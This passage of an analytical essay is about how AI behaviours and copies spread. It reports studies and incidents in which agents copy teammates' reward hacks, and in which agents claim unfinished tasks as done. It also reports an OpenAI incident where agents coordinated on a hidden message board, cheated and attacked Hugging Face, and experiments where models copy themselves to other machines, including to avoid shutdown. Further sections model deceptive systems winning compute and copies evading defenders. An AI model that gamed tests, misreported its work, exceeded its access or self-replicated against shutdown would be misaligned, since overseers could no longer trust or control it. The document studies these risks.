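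But surplus copies probably do little to help a model in the long run. An operator who notices the bill can cap the number of copies or switch to another model, so a tendency to overcopy may increase a model's running copies at first and reduce them later. The tendency would last longest where nobody watches the costs. Zhang and colleagues point out that many individual developers give agents direct control of a cluster without the access limits that large companies use.

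### Cheating by example

A habit can spread through a fleet without any new copies. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on cheating, with designs and predictions fixed in advance. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, about four-fifths of which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. A cheating agent might write code that recognised the faulty test and returned the wrong answer that test required. Agents in teams could open a file that showed their teammates' latest code and, usually, whether an automatic check had accepted it.

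Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone, but 94% cheated when their file showed a teammate's cheat that had been accepted. Among agents that saw only honest work, 4% cheated. In GPT-4.1, a single example raised cheating from 9% to 86%, and two more raised it only to 94%.

In new teams, where the file was still empty and agents had no example to copy, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Of 68 agents who worked alone but received that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with four of 68 team agents who didn't receive it.

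An accepted cheat shows other agents that cheating works and how to do it. The acceptance matters, because copying fell from 96% to 68% when an added line said that an audit had reversed it. But seeing how to cheat also has an effect. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the file cheated too. Rejecting bad work is therefore a weak safeguard if other agents can still read it.

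Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Other Claude models may behave differently. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far one agent's cheating could spread. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels, and one planted agent cheated in every round. The share of cheaters grew from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Imitation may not explain the whole gap, since in a separate test 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail. When honest agents in the networks posted warnings, cheating reached only 12%. But in small teams, 82% of agents cheated after a warning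 if the system had already accepted the cheat, compared with 20% if the cheat carried no label.

The automatic check rewarded the cheat, which explains more of this spread than human preference does. Human preference explains little, because people had already stated what they wanted in the instructions, and most agents that saw an accepted cheat did the opposite. People had written the check too, but it measured what they wanted poorly, like the score in the Darwin Gödel Machine that rewarded an agent for removing its markers.

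### The message board at OpenAI

In July 2026, habits spread among agents in a test that had nothing to do with imitation. OpenAI was measuring its agents' hacking skills and, by mistake, had given many of them impossible tasks. It had meant to keep the agents apart, but some found a way to leave each other messages. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used this unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, the model repository. (METR is an independent group that evaluates AI models.)

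OpenAI's researchers started tens of thousands of agents, so people, not the agents, decided how many copies ran. But behaviors that nobody at OpenAI had permitted spread on the board, including ways to cheat, a readiness to work for the group, and finally the attack.

Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for some hours before the attack joined in, but that figure doesn't measure how often agents picked up the behavior from one another. Anderson points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. About 95% of the agents also ran on the same internal model, so we would expect them to react similarly to the same opportunity.

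The agents' recorded reasoning suggests that most joined for their own purposes. METR had an AI system sort the motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, but didn't check the results in detail. Ninety-seven were seeking information about how the test was scored, or access to the scoring program. Only 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. At least one agent judged the attack malicious and stayed out.

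The personal mailboxes that agents created on the board, a harmless habit, show how hard it is to tell imitation from reinvention. An agent created the first on 9 July, and nobody used it. About five hours later another agent created one, apparently without having seen the first. The earliest clear case of copying that METR found came some eight hours after that, when an agent looked at a third mailbox and made one like it. Copies of one model facing the same problem may well invent the same solution, so counting mailboxes would overstate how much the agents learned from each other.

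Some agents also gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn from the result, sometimes under pressure from other agents. Among animals, a trait that stops its carriers from reproducing usually dies out, but a habit on a message board can spread even if it ends the run of every agent that adopts it, as long as other agents read about it first.

OpenAI had some warning before the Hugging Face breach and could have prevented it. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team saw agents in testing reach the open internet in late May, and that an alert in June didn't stop the evaluation.

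### What outlasts a run

A language model's weights normally stay fixed while an agent works. Anything the agent picks up from a teammate is in its context, the text it is working from, and is lost when the run ends. Vaid tested how long a cheating habit lasts. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem with an empty file in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the corresponding rates were 39% and 32%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

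In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the habit had faded, because even agents working alone cheated only 7% of the time. Something about that problem may have discouraged cheating.

Shared files can carry a habit further, even to agents that were not running when it began. The agent that started OpenAI's main message board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and much more time left, which then directed a large part of the cheating. After the period that METR studied, another set of agents found the board and adopted the earlier agents' way of signing messages.

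Deleting the files breaks this chain, but the behaviour can still return. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the storage system that held an earlier board, which erased the messages. Two days later, new agents had set up other boards. Anderson argues that clearing out groups of agents favours the most persistent ones, which would make this a kind of selection. But selection requires inheritance, and the agent that started the main board didn't know about the board just before it. A simpler explanation is that the same kind of model, stuck on the same kind of task, produced the same solution again. Consistent with this, Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites*, reports that outside researchers found traces on at least 12 more websites of what they believe was a separate group of OpenAI agents, some of which had left each other messages there.

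Training can make a temporary habit last. If an agent passes a test by copying a teammate's cheat, and its developer's training rewards that result, similar cheating becomes more likely. Every later copy of the model then starts with that tendency without having read anyone's code. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI traced the July attack back to 7 May, when its researchers gave an unreleased model training tasks that should have been impossible. The Next Web adds that OpenAI found its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. This makes it plausible that training strengthened the habit, but METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose.

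Text about the incident could also reach later models, as other machine-written text does. Anderson expects accounts of it to appear in future training data but doesn't expect a large effect from this one case. He also cites work by Papadopoulos and colleagues on ideas that spread between agents, which found that the risk has so far been easy to reduce. If developers can identify runs with copied cheats, they can leave those runs out of training. The automatic check in Vaid's experiments would not have identified them, because it recorded the cheats as successes.

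## Models that copy themselves to new machines

The extra copies on a cluster and the habits on OpenAI's message board spread on computers that somebody had provided for the agents. In *autonomous replication*, a model obtains computing power elsewhere and starts a working copy of itself there without human help. The copying is unpermitted spread if nobody with authority over the new machine has allowed it. Such copies have no customer who can switch provider and no operator who can cap their number.

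Almost all the evidence comes from tests, and every test so far has made some steps easier than they would be outside a laboratory. A success rate therefore means little unless we know which steps the model had to complete by itself.

### Four abilities

In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *RepliBench*, a benchmark for the skills involved in autonomous replication. It divides replication into four abilities and tests each separately in a closed environment, with simulated versions of services such as cloud providers.

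| Ability | Example of a task | Models in early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining resources | Opening a cloud account; passing an identity check | Good at renting computers, but always failed the identity check |
| Getting hold of the weights | Moving weights off a protected server | Failed against the more realistic protections |
| Starting a copy | Setting up a copy that can then set up another | Struggled |
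| Keeping it running | Managing a network of machines over a long period | Struggled to set up lasting copies from scratch |

Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues report testing five leading models on 86 tasks in 20 families, though AISI's summary also gives the figures as 65 tasks and seven models. With ten attempts at each task, the best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on the hardest versions of nine. Black and colleagues concluded that the models, which are now long out of date, did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly.

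AISI cautioned that a model with high scores on all four abilities might still fail to combine them, although a model that lacks one probably can't replicate. If a model succeeds at each of four independent steps 80% of the time, it completes all four only 41% of the time.

Some failures also had little to do with ability. Models claimed to have finished tasks they hadn't started, refused after noticing that they were in a simulation, or skipped parts that seemed ethically dubious. A low score can therefore understate a model's ability.

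### Copying with and without a break-in

A month before RepliBench, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) at Fudan University in Shanghai reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. They asked 32 AI systems to copy themselves onto another device, without explaining how, and 11 succeeded at least once in ten trials. A trial counted as a success only if the model and its agent software were both running on the new device and answering requests, and the copy could keep going if the original stopped.

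Pan and colleagues mostly tested open-weight models because of this last condition. If an agent copies only its scaffold and keeps calling a closed model, the developer can stop the original and the copy by turning off one server.

The two results are compatible because the Fudan systems didn't need most of the abilities that RepliBench measures. They already had access to the target device, so they didn't have to pay for a computer or break into one. They also had their own weights and only needed to transfer them. They still had to find out which software was missing, install it and get the copy working, which mainly requires the third ability.

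Success rates rose with model size, from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) to 70% for one with 123 billion. These rates are rough, since one success in ten trials is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 45%. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?* criticizes an earlier Fudan paper, in which two models copied themselves in 50% and 90% of trials, for similar statistical gaps. But small samples matter less when testing whether a system can copy itself at all, because a single clear success shows that it can.

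In May 2026 Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, published a harder test in which agents had to break into the target computer before copying themselves to it. Live in the Future's *AI Self-Replication Jumped from 6% to 81% in One Year* reports that the success rate of leading models had risen from 6% to 81% in twelve months. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best result. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached only 33%, so the trend depends heavily on which models are compared. Some of the copies then broke into other machines and installed copies there.

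The targets were deliberately weak. As Live in the Future explains, each ran a flawed web application that a competent administrator would have patched, on a machine with chips suitable for running a model. Palisade told the agents to replicate, and the scaffold approved all their commands without human review. In Palisade's public simulator, a capable model could make 13,000 copies in 12 hours, doubling about every 53 minutes, if vulnerable machines never ran out and nobody defended them. Palisade presents this as an upper limit, not a forecast.

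The copies behind the 81% figure were of a model other than Claude. Claude is a closed model, so an agent running on it can't simply take its weights along. In tests of this kind, closed models install a different model to act for them. Claude's success then adds copies to the other model's lineage and none to its own, so a model can be very good at replicating AI systems without gaining any evolutionary fitness.

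### A model on fifteen television boxes

Computers that can run a large model are expensive, and their owners tend to guard them. This limits how far a self-copying model could spread, unless it can run on cheaper hardware. Zhou and Freeman tested this possibility for Anthropic, with household devices such as smart ovens and television boxes in mind. Their research included three experiments and was published in October 2026 as *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*.

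The first tested whether a small model could get a model working on unfamiliar hardware. A model with 9 billion parameters succeeded on eight of nine types. Ordinary malicious software usually works only on the devices its author planned for, so this ability would help a program that has to spread across many kinds of device.

The second experiment tested whether cheap devices could run a useful model. The researchers bought 15 Android TV boxes for about $55 each (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). No single box had enough memory for Google's Gemma 4, a model with 26 billion parameters, so they split it across all 15. It ran at less than half a token per second (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*). At that speed, an agent that needs to write 40,000 tokens to set up its next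 copy would take at least 22 hours. People split the model, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model could arrange this by itself.

The third came closest to self-replication. The researchers built a simulated network of eight cloud computers that behaved like Android devices and put an AI worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to the next) on one of them. The worm had to find the other machines, copy itself to them and set up a working model on each. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to do them all in sequence.

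Zhou and Freeman expect a worm of this kind to spread slowly, doubling every few days. At one doubling every three days, a single infected device would become two million in about nine weeks. Stanciuc mentions a real network of that size, Kimwolf, made up of more than two million hijacked devices, mostly off-brand Android TV boxes. It would be poorly suited to running an AI system, because all those devices together would have about as much computing power as 40 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

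A worm's size also makes it easier to notice, because internet providers could detect large files moving between devices that don't normally communicate. But an agent doesn't always need to take a model with it. The text files that set up an agent such as OpenClaw, the personal assistant that MOSS repairs, total about 50 kilobytes, roughly a millionth of the size of a 26-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter. An agent that copied only these files would produce very little traffic, but it would still need a model to run on, and whoever supplied that model could cut it off.

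When small models left notes for later copies of themselves, success at the set-up task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones, even though the weights stayed the same. In Lo and Zhao's terms, this is Lamarckian change, because each copy passed on something it had learned. Identical models can therefore get better at spreading over generations without anyone retraining them.

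### The objections and the forecast

Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) noted that the tests left out some security steps. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, saw this as one of several reasons to reject the conclusion. Nolan quotes his objections that Anthropic's own software launched the worm, that its instructions told it to spread, and that the target machines were "deliberately left unauthenticated", so anyone on the network could get in.

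The open machines seriously limit the result, but for a different reason than the one Kurtzer gives. Millions of real devices have poor security, as Kimwolf showed, but a worm has to find out which ones and how to get into them, and the experiment skipped that step. So we can't use GLM-5.2's four successes in five trials to estimate how fast it would spread through real homes. We can still learn from the result about the later steps, which earlier worms never had to perform because they didn't carry a language model.

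Like Kurtzer, the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and the technology news site The Register criticised the study. According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), critics objected that the controlling model ran elsewhere. This seems to me the strongest objection.

Full reproduction requires each new copy to be able to make the next one using only what it has. A worm directed by a model on a separate server doesn't meet this requirement, because turning off that server stops the worm, however many devices it has reached. The Fudan researchers left out closed models for the same reason. The three experiments show that small models can install a model on many devices, that cheap devices can slowly run one, and that a larger model can spread across an easy network. They don't show one system doing all of this on the hardware it has taken over.

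In June 2026 researchers from the University of Toronto, the University of Cambridge and other institutions built a prototype virus for more powerful machines. It runs its model on the graphics chips of each computer it infects, and uses the model to work out how to infect others. Clark, in *Import AI 467*, calls such viruses self-sustaining. The objection about a separate server therefore applies to Anthropic's study but not to this virus. It is still uncertain whether a self-sustaining virus could keep spreading on cheap devices, where each step takes far longer.

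Zhou and Freeman forecast that if small models keep improving at their past rate, they will match GLM-5.2's performance on the simplified test by the end of 2026. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published results that confirm or refute this. Even a confirmation would show less than it might seem to, because the test is simplified.

Small models have already replicated under favourable conditions. Models with 14 billion parameters did so at Fudan in 2025, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6, with 27 billion, succeeded in a third of Palisade's trials. The forecast is about whether small models can reliably carry out a longer chain of steps. A worm depends on that reliability because its population grows only if each copy makes more than one lasting copy on average. A model that usually fails halfway makes too few copies to replace those that owners delete or shut down.

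Anthropic sells access to closed models, which compete with the open-weight models that the study warns about. This commercial interest is a reason for other groups to repeat the work, but the criticisms of the study's design from Kurtzer and others are more useful for judging the result.

### Breaking in, breaking out and escaping

News reports in 2026 often described AI systems as having "escaped", which can mean several things. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes four types of rogue activity. An AI system *breaks in* when it gets into a computer without permission, and *breaks out* when it gets past the limits of the environment it is supposed to run in. Both have happened. Sourbut considers the other two, *full escape* and *insider infiltration*, still hypothetical, though perhaps not for long.

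Sourbut's main example is the July attack on Hugging Face. The Economist's *Why the OpenAI escape is the most worrying AI mishap yet* (2026) describes the attack as involving no person. The Anthropic models that compromised real systems during the tests with Irregular didn't have to break out first, because their test machines were already online. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the models treated the real systems as part of the exercise.

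A model that breaks into a company's server and reads its files has done harm, but it hasn't spread, because it still runs where it ran before. If its developer stops the test, the activity ends. To escape fully, the model would have to keep running on machines outside its developer's control, which takes all four of RepliBench's abilities. Breaking into a server involves at most one of them, obtaining resources.

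Later reports don't change this picture. On 30 November 2026, Miner's *"The AI Escaped" Is Four Different Stories* sorted the year's headlines into four groups: the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic's misconfigured tests, a security problem involving Cursor, and a controlled study. None of them covers a model setting up lasting copies of itself on strangers' machines. That is some evidence that it hadn't happened, although a successful escape might be hard to spot, especially if the copies did little to attract attention.

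Live in the Future reports that Anthropic dropped self-replication from its safety thresholds about three months before Palisade published its results, and that OpenAI had reclassified it as a subject for research. Only a year earlier, the Fudan paper had described it as one of the few red lines common to international statements on AI safety. A self-replication threshold could affect whether a company releases a closed model, but it would have no effect on open-weight models that people have already downloaded, which are the ones most able to copy themselves.

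### Who wants the copies?

Self-copying models fit the reduction claim worst of the six cases. If a worm spreading among television boxes has two variants, the one that can run on more brands of box will probably spread further. The owners of the boxes, the company that published the model and the person who released the worm might all prefer the other variant, but their preference makes no difference if none of them can reach the copies. How far each variant spreads depends on which devices it can reach and what software they can run.

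The owners of infected machines can at best unplug them, and most would not know their machines were infected. By contrast, customers can stop using a router, and designers can rewrite a benchmark.

People still make the spread possible. Someone published the weights, manufacturers sold devices with poor security, and customers bought them because they were cheap. These choices explain how a worm could get in, but not why that worm would succeed rather than a rival.

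The better defence of the reduction claim is that a person ordered the copying in most of the tests. Pan and colleagues asked their systems to replicate, Palisade told its agents to, and Anthropic gave its worm the task of spreading. If a criminal released a similar worm to earn money, it would serve a human purpose, as an addictive product does in Boudry's argument. The criminal would also have chosen the model, so a human preference would explain why that model was spreading rather than another.

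There are exceptions, but they come from artificial situations. Pan and colleagues gave some systems an unrelated task and let them discover that people intended to shut them down. In some trials the system copied itself to another device without being told to. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* mentions a simulation in which an older version of ChatGPT tried to copy itself to another drive after learning that it was about to be shut down. These results show that a model can try to copy itself as a step towards some other goal. They are much weaker evidence of how often one would do so in ordinary use, where few agents come across both a plan to replace them and a machine they could easily copy themselves to.

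AISI thinks a lack of ability, more than a lack of motive, may be keeping models from replicating in the real world. Its own tests give some reason to doubt this, since a few models refused or skipped parts of the task even when told to do it. But one model that doesn't refuse is enough to start a population of copies, so it matters less how common refusal is.

A worm can also keep spreading after the person who ordered it to spread no longer wants it to. It copies its instructions along with its weights, so each new copy receives the order. Copies that lose the order, or that run on a model that refuses to follow it, make no further copies, so later copies come only from those that kept the order and followed it. Chain letters persist in the same way. A chain letter can still be in circulation decades after it was written because it includes a request to copy it.

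The human order therefore explains the first copy better than the thousandth. If the worm's author can still send commands to every copy, they remain in charge, and the spread is closer to a standing permission that they can withdraw. If they can't, their preference helps explain how the worm began but no longer controls its spread, much as breeders shaped feral pigeons' ancestors but don't choose which pigeons breed now.

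### Does removal breed better evaders?

Internet providers, security companies and the owners of infected machines would try to remove the copies, but this could arguably make the problem worse. If defenders find some copies more easily than others, the hard-to-find ones will survive and make the next generation. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics for the same reason, even though doctors prescribe the drugs to kill them.

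This could happen quickly. Suppose copies double every three days, or grow by about 26% a day, and defenders remove a quarter of them daily. The population then shrinks by about 5.5% a day. But if a few copies are harder to find and defenders remove only 15% of those daily, that group grows by about 7% a day. Starting from 1,000 ordinary copies and ten elusive ones, after 60 days there would be about 33 ordinary copies and 610 elusive ones. In the first weeks, defenders would see the total fall and might think they were winning.

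The defenders' preferences affect what happens throughout this example, but that doesn't support the reduction claim. The defenders want to remove both variants, and the elusive one does better because they are worse at finding it, not because anyone prefers it.

Boudry replies that computer viruses have not evolved beyond human control, even though people have been removing them imperfectly for decades, which should have been ample time for this kind of selection. In *What Happens When AI Starts Self-Replicating?*, Bonifacic (2026) likewise calls the threat of self-replicating AI "less novel than it seems".

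I think the reply succeeds against the simplest version of the argument. Selection needs a difference that copies inherit. If some copies survive only because nobody checks the machines they are on, their offspring on other machines will be as easy to find as any others, so removal won't have made later copies better at evading detection. Removal has selected for evasion among computer viruses, but people have supplied nearly all of the variation. Ordinary viruses mostly make exact copies of themselves, and those that scramble their own code to avoid detection were designed to by programmers. When a new virus gets past the defences, it is usually because a person studied those defences and wrote a better virus.

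An AI worm might not need a person to adapt it. Zhou and Freeman point out that it could work out how to use unfamiliar devices, and in their experiment, notes carried useful discoveries from one generation to the next. A copy that noticed what had led defenders to a neighbouring device could record that too. We can learn little about this possibility from decades of experience with computer viruses, because no earlier virus could do this.

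There are also reasons to doubt that the notes would be enough for open-ended evolution. All copies of a worm share the same weights, so a weakness in one is likely to be a weakness in the rest, and a network of television boxes has little computing power to spare for training better weights. Notes can also be wrong, and a small model may fail to detect the errors. The 84% success rate was for a task on which a copy could check its success by testing whether the new model ran. A copy gets no such signal when it avoids removal, and it can't record its mistakes after defenders remove it.

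A more direct test would run copies in a closed network over many generations, with no instruction to hide, while defenders removed the ones they found. Researchers could then measure whether later copies became harder to find. Repeating the test with the notes deleted at each step would also help. If evasion improved only when copies could read the notes, copies would be inheriting the ability through the notes, and defenders would know to find and erase them.

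For now, the defenders' main advantage is slow growth. If copies double every three days, removing just over a fifth of them each day is enough to shrink the population, provided the defenders can remove the hardest-to-find copies at that rate too. At Palisade's upper limit of one doubling every 53 minutes, they would have to remove more than half of all copies every hour.

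## A mathematical model of humans allocating computing power while AI systems design successors

A worm on hijacked television boxes takes its computing power without anyone's permission. Inside AI companies, people still decide which systems get computing power, even as those systems write more of the code for their successors. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models an extreme version in which programs design all their own successors and people decide only how much computing power each program's successors get. Even with complete control over computing power, people in this model can end up with systems that deceive them.

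### The Price equation

Harris starts from the Price equation, which describes how the average value of any trait changes from one generation to the next. If z is the trait and f is fitness, the average changes by

Cov(f/f̄, z) + Σ s(z′ − z).

Here f̄ is the average fitness, z′ is the average trait value among a system's successors, and s is each kind of system's share of the population after weighting by fitness. The first term, a covariance, measures selection and is positive if systems with more of the trait get more successors. The second term measures transmission, meaning how successors differ on average from the systems that designed them.

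Suppose half of the systems in a population solve 10 problems on a test and the other half solve 20, so the average is 15. People give the better half three times as much computing power as the other half. Its share rises to three quarters and the average rises to 17.5, so selection adds 2.5. But if every system designs a successor that solves four fewer problems than it does, transmission subtracts 4. The new average is 13.5, which is lower than the original even though people gave more computing power to the better systems.

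The equation can't be used to predict whether this will happen. As *Price's equation made clear* explains, it is a mathematical identity that only splits a change into two terms. Both terms may also differ in the next generation, a limitation that *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* discusses as "dynamical insufficiency". To predict anything, we need a model of what determines the two terms. In Harris's model, people set the fitness in the first term and the programs determine the successors in the second.

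### Programs on a branching tree

In each generation of the model, two things happen.

1. People set a fitness f for each program, which is the amount of computing power they allocate to its descendants.
2. Each program designs successors. Q is a table of probabilities that gives the chance of each program producing each possible successor.

If y lists how much of each program is running and F is a table with the fitnesses on its diagonal, the next generation is QFy. Multiplying by F scales the amount of each program by its fitness, and multiplying by Q then divides the result among the new designs.

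For example, suppose 100 copies of a program have a fitness of 2, and the program produces design P 70% of the time and design R 30% of the time. The next generation has 140 copies of P and 60 of R. If people then give P a fitness of 1 and R a fitness of 3, P's line has 140 copies a generation later and R's has 180. People made R's line larger, but they could only do this because the first program had produced R.

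Harris arranges the programs on an infinite tree because self-design goes in one direction. A mutation in DNA is usually small and roughly reversible, but an AI system could design a successor that has little in common with it. Returning to an earlier design by accident is also almost impossible, because the number of possible one-terabyte programs has about 2.4 trillion digits.

Programs in the tree can't communicate, combine parts of two lineages, or change how they design successors in response to their rivals or to people, though all of these happen in practice. The tree therefore leaves out distillation from a rival's model and habits copied from a teammate. The model also gives people no direct influence over Q, although today's developers can edit a proposed design or tell a system what to build.

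A program's immediate fitness doesn't determine how well its descendants do. Harris therefore defines a *lineage exponent*, the factor by which a program's descendants multiply per generation in the long run. If Z(s) is the size of the lineage after s generations, starting from one unit, the exponent is the limit of

Z(s)^(1/s)

as s grows, provided the limit exists.

Suppose program X has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1.5, while program Y has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After one generation, X's lineage is three times as large as Y's. After five, Y's is slightly larger, at 16 units to 15.2, and X's share then shrinks towards zero. The lineage exponents, 1.5 for X and 2 for Y, predict this outcome, but someone who tested only the current programs would choose X because its own fitness is higher.

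### When fitness rises

We might expect average fitness to rise, because people keep giving more computing power to the fitter programs. Fisher's fundamental theorem, a classic result in biology, guarantees this if offspring are exact copies of their parents. The transmission term is then zero, and average fitness rises each generation by the variance in fitness divided by its mean.

Programs that design their successors don't make exact copies of themselves, and Harris shows that their fitness can fall indefinitely. For example, each program might be able to design only one possible successor, which is less fit than the program that designed it. People would then have no better alternative to give computing power to, so careful judgement wouldn't help them.

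One way to limit the damage is to require every program to have at least a fixed chance, η, of designing a successor as fit as itself. Then, if fitness has an upper limit, its long-run geometric average can't fall below η times the highest reachable fitness. This guarantee is weak, because with a highest fitness of 5 and η at 10%, the floor is 0.5, and a population at that level halves every generation.

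Harris also considers a stronger condition, η-locking, which requires every program to have at least a fixed chance η of producing a *locked* copy, one that has the same fitness and only ever copies itself. If fitness also has an upper limit, average fitness converges to the highest reachable value, and almost the whole population ends up with fitness close to that value.

Even a 1% chance of locking can be enough, because the locked copies keep multiplying. Suppose 100 copies of a program with a fitness of 2 produce 200 successors, of which two are locked copies and the other 198 have a fitness of 1. Seven generations later, there are 256 copies descended from the locked pair and still 198 others.

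A developer could imitate locking by keeping old models in service alongside new ones. But the theorem's guarantee holds only if a locked copy keeps its fitness forever, and old models may lose fitness as customers come to expect more.

Locking also guarantees less if fitness has no upper limit. A new program may then be so successful that its successors outnumber all earlier programs, even though many of those successors are useless, and this can happen repeatedly. This would be especially dangerous if a single bad program could cause a catastrophe. Even with an upper limit, a tiny remaining share of such programs could outweigh all the good the rest do.

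### When deception adds to fitness

If people allocate computing power by judging how useful each system seems, a system can gain more of it either by being useful or by misleading them. Harris models a system's fitness as the sum of its usefulness and its deception.

Consider a system that scores 4 for usefulness and 2 for deception, and an honest one that scores 5 for usefulness and 0 for deception. Their fitnesses are 6 and 5, so people give more computing power to the less useful system. If each system designs successors like itself, the ratio of deceptive to honest systems grows by a factor of 1.2 per generation. If the two kinds start with equal shares of the population, the deceptive kind makes up about 86% of it after ten generations, and average usefulness falls from 4.5 to about 4.1.

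People make every allocation in this example, and they would presumably choose the honest system if they could see the difference. Fitness can therefore depend entirely on human decisions and still not reflect human interests.

Harris's theorem leads to a somewhat different outcome because it assumes that usefulness and deception evolve independently. If one possible system scores 4 for usefulness and 2 for deception, and another scores 5 and 0, then a system that scores 5 and 2 is also possible, and it beats both. With locking and an upper limit on fitness, the population approaches the highest reachable levels of both usefulness and deception. Usefulness suffers only if deceiving people takes resources that a system could have spent on its work. But a highly capable and highly deceptive population may be more dangerous than one that has sacrificed some capability.

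People can change the result by detecting deceptive systems and giving them no computing power. If they detect a share d of these systems, the average fitness of the 4 plus 2 system is 6(1 − d), which falls below 5 once d exceeds 1/6. However, detection gives an advantage to successors that hide their deception better, so a detection rate that is high enough at first may later be too low.

Some experimental evidence suggests that competing for approval encourages deception. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents running on six language models bid for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. The client, played by GPT-4o, saw the bidders' claims but not the private profiles describing what they could deliver. After a session, the agents revised their own instructions. With no guidance about honesty, GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48%, and the share of its turns that contained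 deception rose from 64% to 78%. All six models won more often and deceived in more of their turns, although their ability to do the work hadn't changed.

This doesn't establish that the extra deception won the contracts. Agents that revised their instructions with honesty as a goal also won often, and Gemini won every time, although the auditing model still found false claims in their bids. The agents revised their instructions only once, so the experiment can't show what would happen over many rounds. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) found a similar pattern when they optimised models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. This happened even when the models had instructions to stay truthful.

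Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgement. A program judged on a well-defined computing task gains nothing by sounding confident. But it may still find a way to score well without doing what people wanted, as the coding agent that removed its markers did. Harris accepts this and claims only that objective tests could remove the reward for deceiving human evaluators.

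An automated test isn't necessarily objective. GPT-4o was an automatic judge in the bidding experiment, but it had only the bidders' claims to evaluate. An objective test would have compared the work they delivered with what the client needed. That comparison is possible for a program that sorts data, but much harder for one that gives legal advice or proposes a research plan.

### When machines allocate some of the computing power

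Harris assumes that people control all of f. But routers, self-copying worms and agents that manage clusters can all increase the number of running copies without a person deciding each case. The following made-up example, which is not part of Harris's model, illustrates how much this could matter.

Suppose there are two lineages, A and B. In each period, people's decisions multiply A by 1.2 and B by 1.0, while machine channels multiply A by 1.0 and B by 1.5. If a share m of each lineage's growth goes through machine channels, the lineages multiply by

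A: 1.2(1 − m) + 1.0m = 1.2 − 0.2m

B: 1.0(1 − m) + 1.5m = 1 + 0.5m.

B grows faster than A when 1 + 0.5m exceeds 1.2 − 0.2m, which happens when m exceeds 2/7, or about 29%. B could therefore gain on A even if people controlled 70% of the process and consistently favoured A.

This threshold depends on how strongly each side favours its lineage. If people multiplied B by 0.6 each period instead of 1.0, the machines' share of the process, m, would have to reach about 55% before B grew faster than A. Near the threshold, B's relative growth would also be hard to notice. With m at 30%, B takes about 80 periods to double relative to A, but only about ten at 40%.

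The example assumes that m is the same for both lineages and never changes. This roughly fits a router, which makes a new choice for every request, but not a worm, whose copies make more copies by the same route. Suppose only 1% of each lineage starts in machine channels, and all descendants stay in the channel where they started. B then overtakes A after 21 periods, because B's machine-made copies multiply by 1.5 every period, faster than any other group. The 29% threshold disappears, and even a small machine channel eventually determines which lineage is larger.

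The example also leaves out chance, successors that differ from their parents, and people who notice and respond. The value of m does not measure how much control people have lost, because some machine channels apply standards that people wrote, as a router does when it follows a company's budget, while others depend only on which computers a system can reach.

### Two models from November 2026

Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao go further in two papers, making human influence on AI reproduction partial or indirect. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models human and AI populations that affect each other's growth. In the other paper, they compare Darwinian, Lamarckian and agent-directed change, and give people no explicit role in reproduction. An outside evaluator picks the best of the variants that agents produce, and results in the environment determine which lineages grow.

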